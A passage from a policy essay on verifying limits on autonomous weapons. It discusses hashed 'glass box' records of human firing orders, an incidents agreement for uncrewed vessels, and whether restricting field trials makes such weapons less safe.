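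2. When the operator orders an attack, the console saves the part of the recording that leads up to the order. The state keeps this file.
3. A "glass box" on the console, so called because its design is open to everyone, calculates a hash of the file. This is the same kind of digital fingerprint that inspectors could use to detect altered software. The box adds the time of the order, and the two together form a "use of force identifier".
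4. The console sends the identifier to a second glass box on the weapon. That box detects the shot, records the time and stores a hash of the weapon's own data.
5. Inspectors from a treaty organisation regularly collect the identifiers and hashes, which reveal nothing about the attack itself.
6. If other states suspect a violation, the accused state hands over the original recording. The inspectors check it against the hash they already hold, which would reveal any alteration.

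Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, adds that inspectors could randomly choose which attacks to examine, and that a state at war could wait months before handing over its recordings. A single-use drone would send its data to the console before it hit the target. Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible, because armed forces already record their remote-controlled attacks.

The scheme would be easier to use in a trial than in a war, because the console, the drone and the inspectors could all be on one range. Suppose a registered drone makes four attacks (the times are invented):

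| Attack | Order at the console | Shot recorded on the drone | What inspectors could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02:11.4 | 10:02:12.0 | The record fits a human order |
| 2 | None | 10:09:40.3 | No registered console ordered the shot |
| 3 | 10:15:05.8 | 10:15:05.1 | The drone fired before the order |
| 4 | None | None, because the missile was simulated | Nothing |

The two clocks would have to agree closely. Even an order sent through a geostationary satellite arrives in about a quarter of a second, so a half-second difference between the clocks could make a legal shot look like a violation.

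A state could not explain away the second and third attacks by writing a new log, because the inspectors would already hold the hashes. The recording would also show whether the operator had time to look at the target, which a checkpoint in the weapon's software cannot show.

The fourth attack exposes the scheme's main gap, that it can show who fired but not what the software has learned to do. Centaur's simulated missile shots would have left no record. Software could also choose every target in shadow mode while a human fired the weapon, and the records would correctly show a human order each time.

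A party could cheat by using an unregistered drone, or by having a program send the firing command while an operator's hands rested on the controls. Jamming is also a problem, because a drone that loses its link after the operator has marked a target cannot send its final data to the console. Armies want autonomy largely for such situations. Altmann acknowledges that researchers still need to study cheating systematically.

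The scheme would also need on-site inspectors. Gubrud and Altmann, in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, combine it with routine inspections of the places where states develop and test remotely operated or nearly autonomous weapons. Altmann suggests that even before any treaty, a trusted intermediary could hold the hashes and confirm that a recording was genuine. A state accused of an illegal trial could then use the confirmed recording in its defense.

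### An autonomous incidents agreement

Lamberth and Scharre propose an "international autonomous incidents agreement" for uncrewed vessels as an easy first step. They model it on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules on dangerous manoeuvres and harassment between warships and agreed to consult regularly.

The Center for a New American Security, Scharre's think tank, suggests that such an agreement could include rules for encounters between autonomous systems at sea and in the air, notice of deployments in disputed areas, and a hotline (CNAS, 2021). States might also agree that their machines would never fire first.

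The same report considers lights or radio signals that would show how autonomous a machine is. These would work only if states had good reason to tell the truth. A later study, CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), lists a drone's position, its markings and some of its weapons as things that others can verify. According to the study, they cannot readily verify whether the drone is operating remotely or autonomously.

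The 1972 agreement made collisions and near-collisions between the two navies rarer and less severe, but Soviet warships still deliberately bumped American ships in the 1980s. Similar rules would probably not have stopped Russian aircraft from interfering with an American drone over the Black Sea in March 2023, which ended in a collision and the loss of the drone. Such agreements help states avoid accidents but do not restrain a state that wants a confrontation. Rules also fail when obeying them is too dangerous. In the First World War, submarines that surfaced to warn merchant ships, as the law required, became easy targets, and the law collapsed.

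An incidents agreement for field trials would be most useful at sea and in international airspace, where a malfunctioning prototype could meet another country's ship or aircraft. It would reveal almost nothing about the software. A state could obey the agreement throughout a trial and then load more aggressive software for a war, so the agreement could not support a ban.

### Do limits on testing make weapons less safe?

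The most serious objection to limits on trials is that autonomous weapons need testing for safety. Supporters of nuclear test bans have sometimes argued that doubts about untested warheads are useful because they discourage a first strike. Suppose a state wants to destroy 100 enemy missile silos with one warhead each. If 90 per cent of the warheads work, about ten silos survive, and if 70 per cent work, about 30 do. The doubt matters much less for retaliation, because an attacker has to fear even a few working warheads.

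This argument does not apply to autonomous weapons. An unreliable warhead usually fails to explode, while an unreliable autonomous drone may attack the wrong target. An army used to losing cheap drones may also deploy them despite its doubts. Showing an error rate below 1 per cent takes 299 faultless trials. If a treaty allowed 30 live trials a year in autonomous mode, these would take almost ten years, provided the software never changed, and a state under pressure would probably not wait that long.

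Legal reviews also depend on test results. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires the states that are party to it to determine whether a new weapon would break international law. The United States is not a party, but it conducts reviews under its own policy. A lawyer cannot judge whether a drone distinguishes soldiers from civilians without knowing how often it fails, and in what conditions. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) describes trust in a system's performance as an indirect form of human control. If nobody approves each attack, much of the remaining human control comes from testing.

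The objection applies to bans and caps, but much less to rules that require notice or observation. A developer could announce 299 trials as easily as 30. A government that fears an embarrassing failure in front of foreign observers may still move trials indoors or hold fewer of them. Inviting observers to a few demonstrations, but not to routine trials, would reduce that risk.

States could also publish how they test without publishing the results. CNAS's 2021 report compares this to legal reviews of weapons, which the US government promotes without sharing its reviews of specific weapons. But a rival might learn to test better and so build better weapons. Whether that is worse than facing a rival's unreliable weapons depends on who is at risk. Soldiers under attack would prefer the enemy's drones to malfunction, but malfunctions are the greater danger for nearby civilians and for governments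 trying to avoid an accidental war.

### Which measures could support a ban

Notices, observers, declared ranges and an incidents agreement can build confidence, but none can establish that a state is keeping a ban on autonomous weapons. They are still worth having because they reduce the risk of accidents and give honest states a way to answer accusations. They may also lead to stricter measures. Baker points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. China, however, tends to see trust as a condition for verification rather than its result, according to CNAS's 2024 study. Launch notices, which China already exchanges with Russia, are therefore a more promising start than glass boxes.

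Only the sealed records directly address the forbidden act. They could support a rule that a human must order every live shot from a registered large aircraft or ship, in trials as well as in war. There are few enough of these craft to register, and inspectors could visit their bases. The same rule would be little more than a pledge for small drones, because they are numerous and easy to hide.

A ban on live-weapon trials in autonomous mode could also use these records, but it would do little to slow the weapon's development, because developers could go on training and testing the software with simulated weapons. Extending the ban to simulated weapons would take away the trials that reveal dangerous mistakes, and the glass boxes could not be used to enforce it. It would probably be better to require a recorded human order for every live shot and keep trials with simulated weapons legal, with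 advance notice for the large systems.
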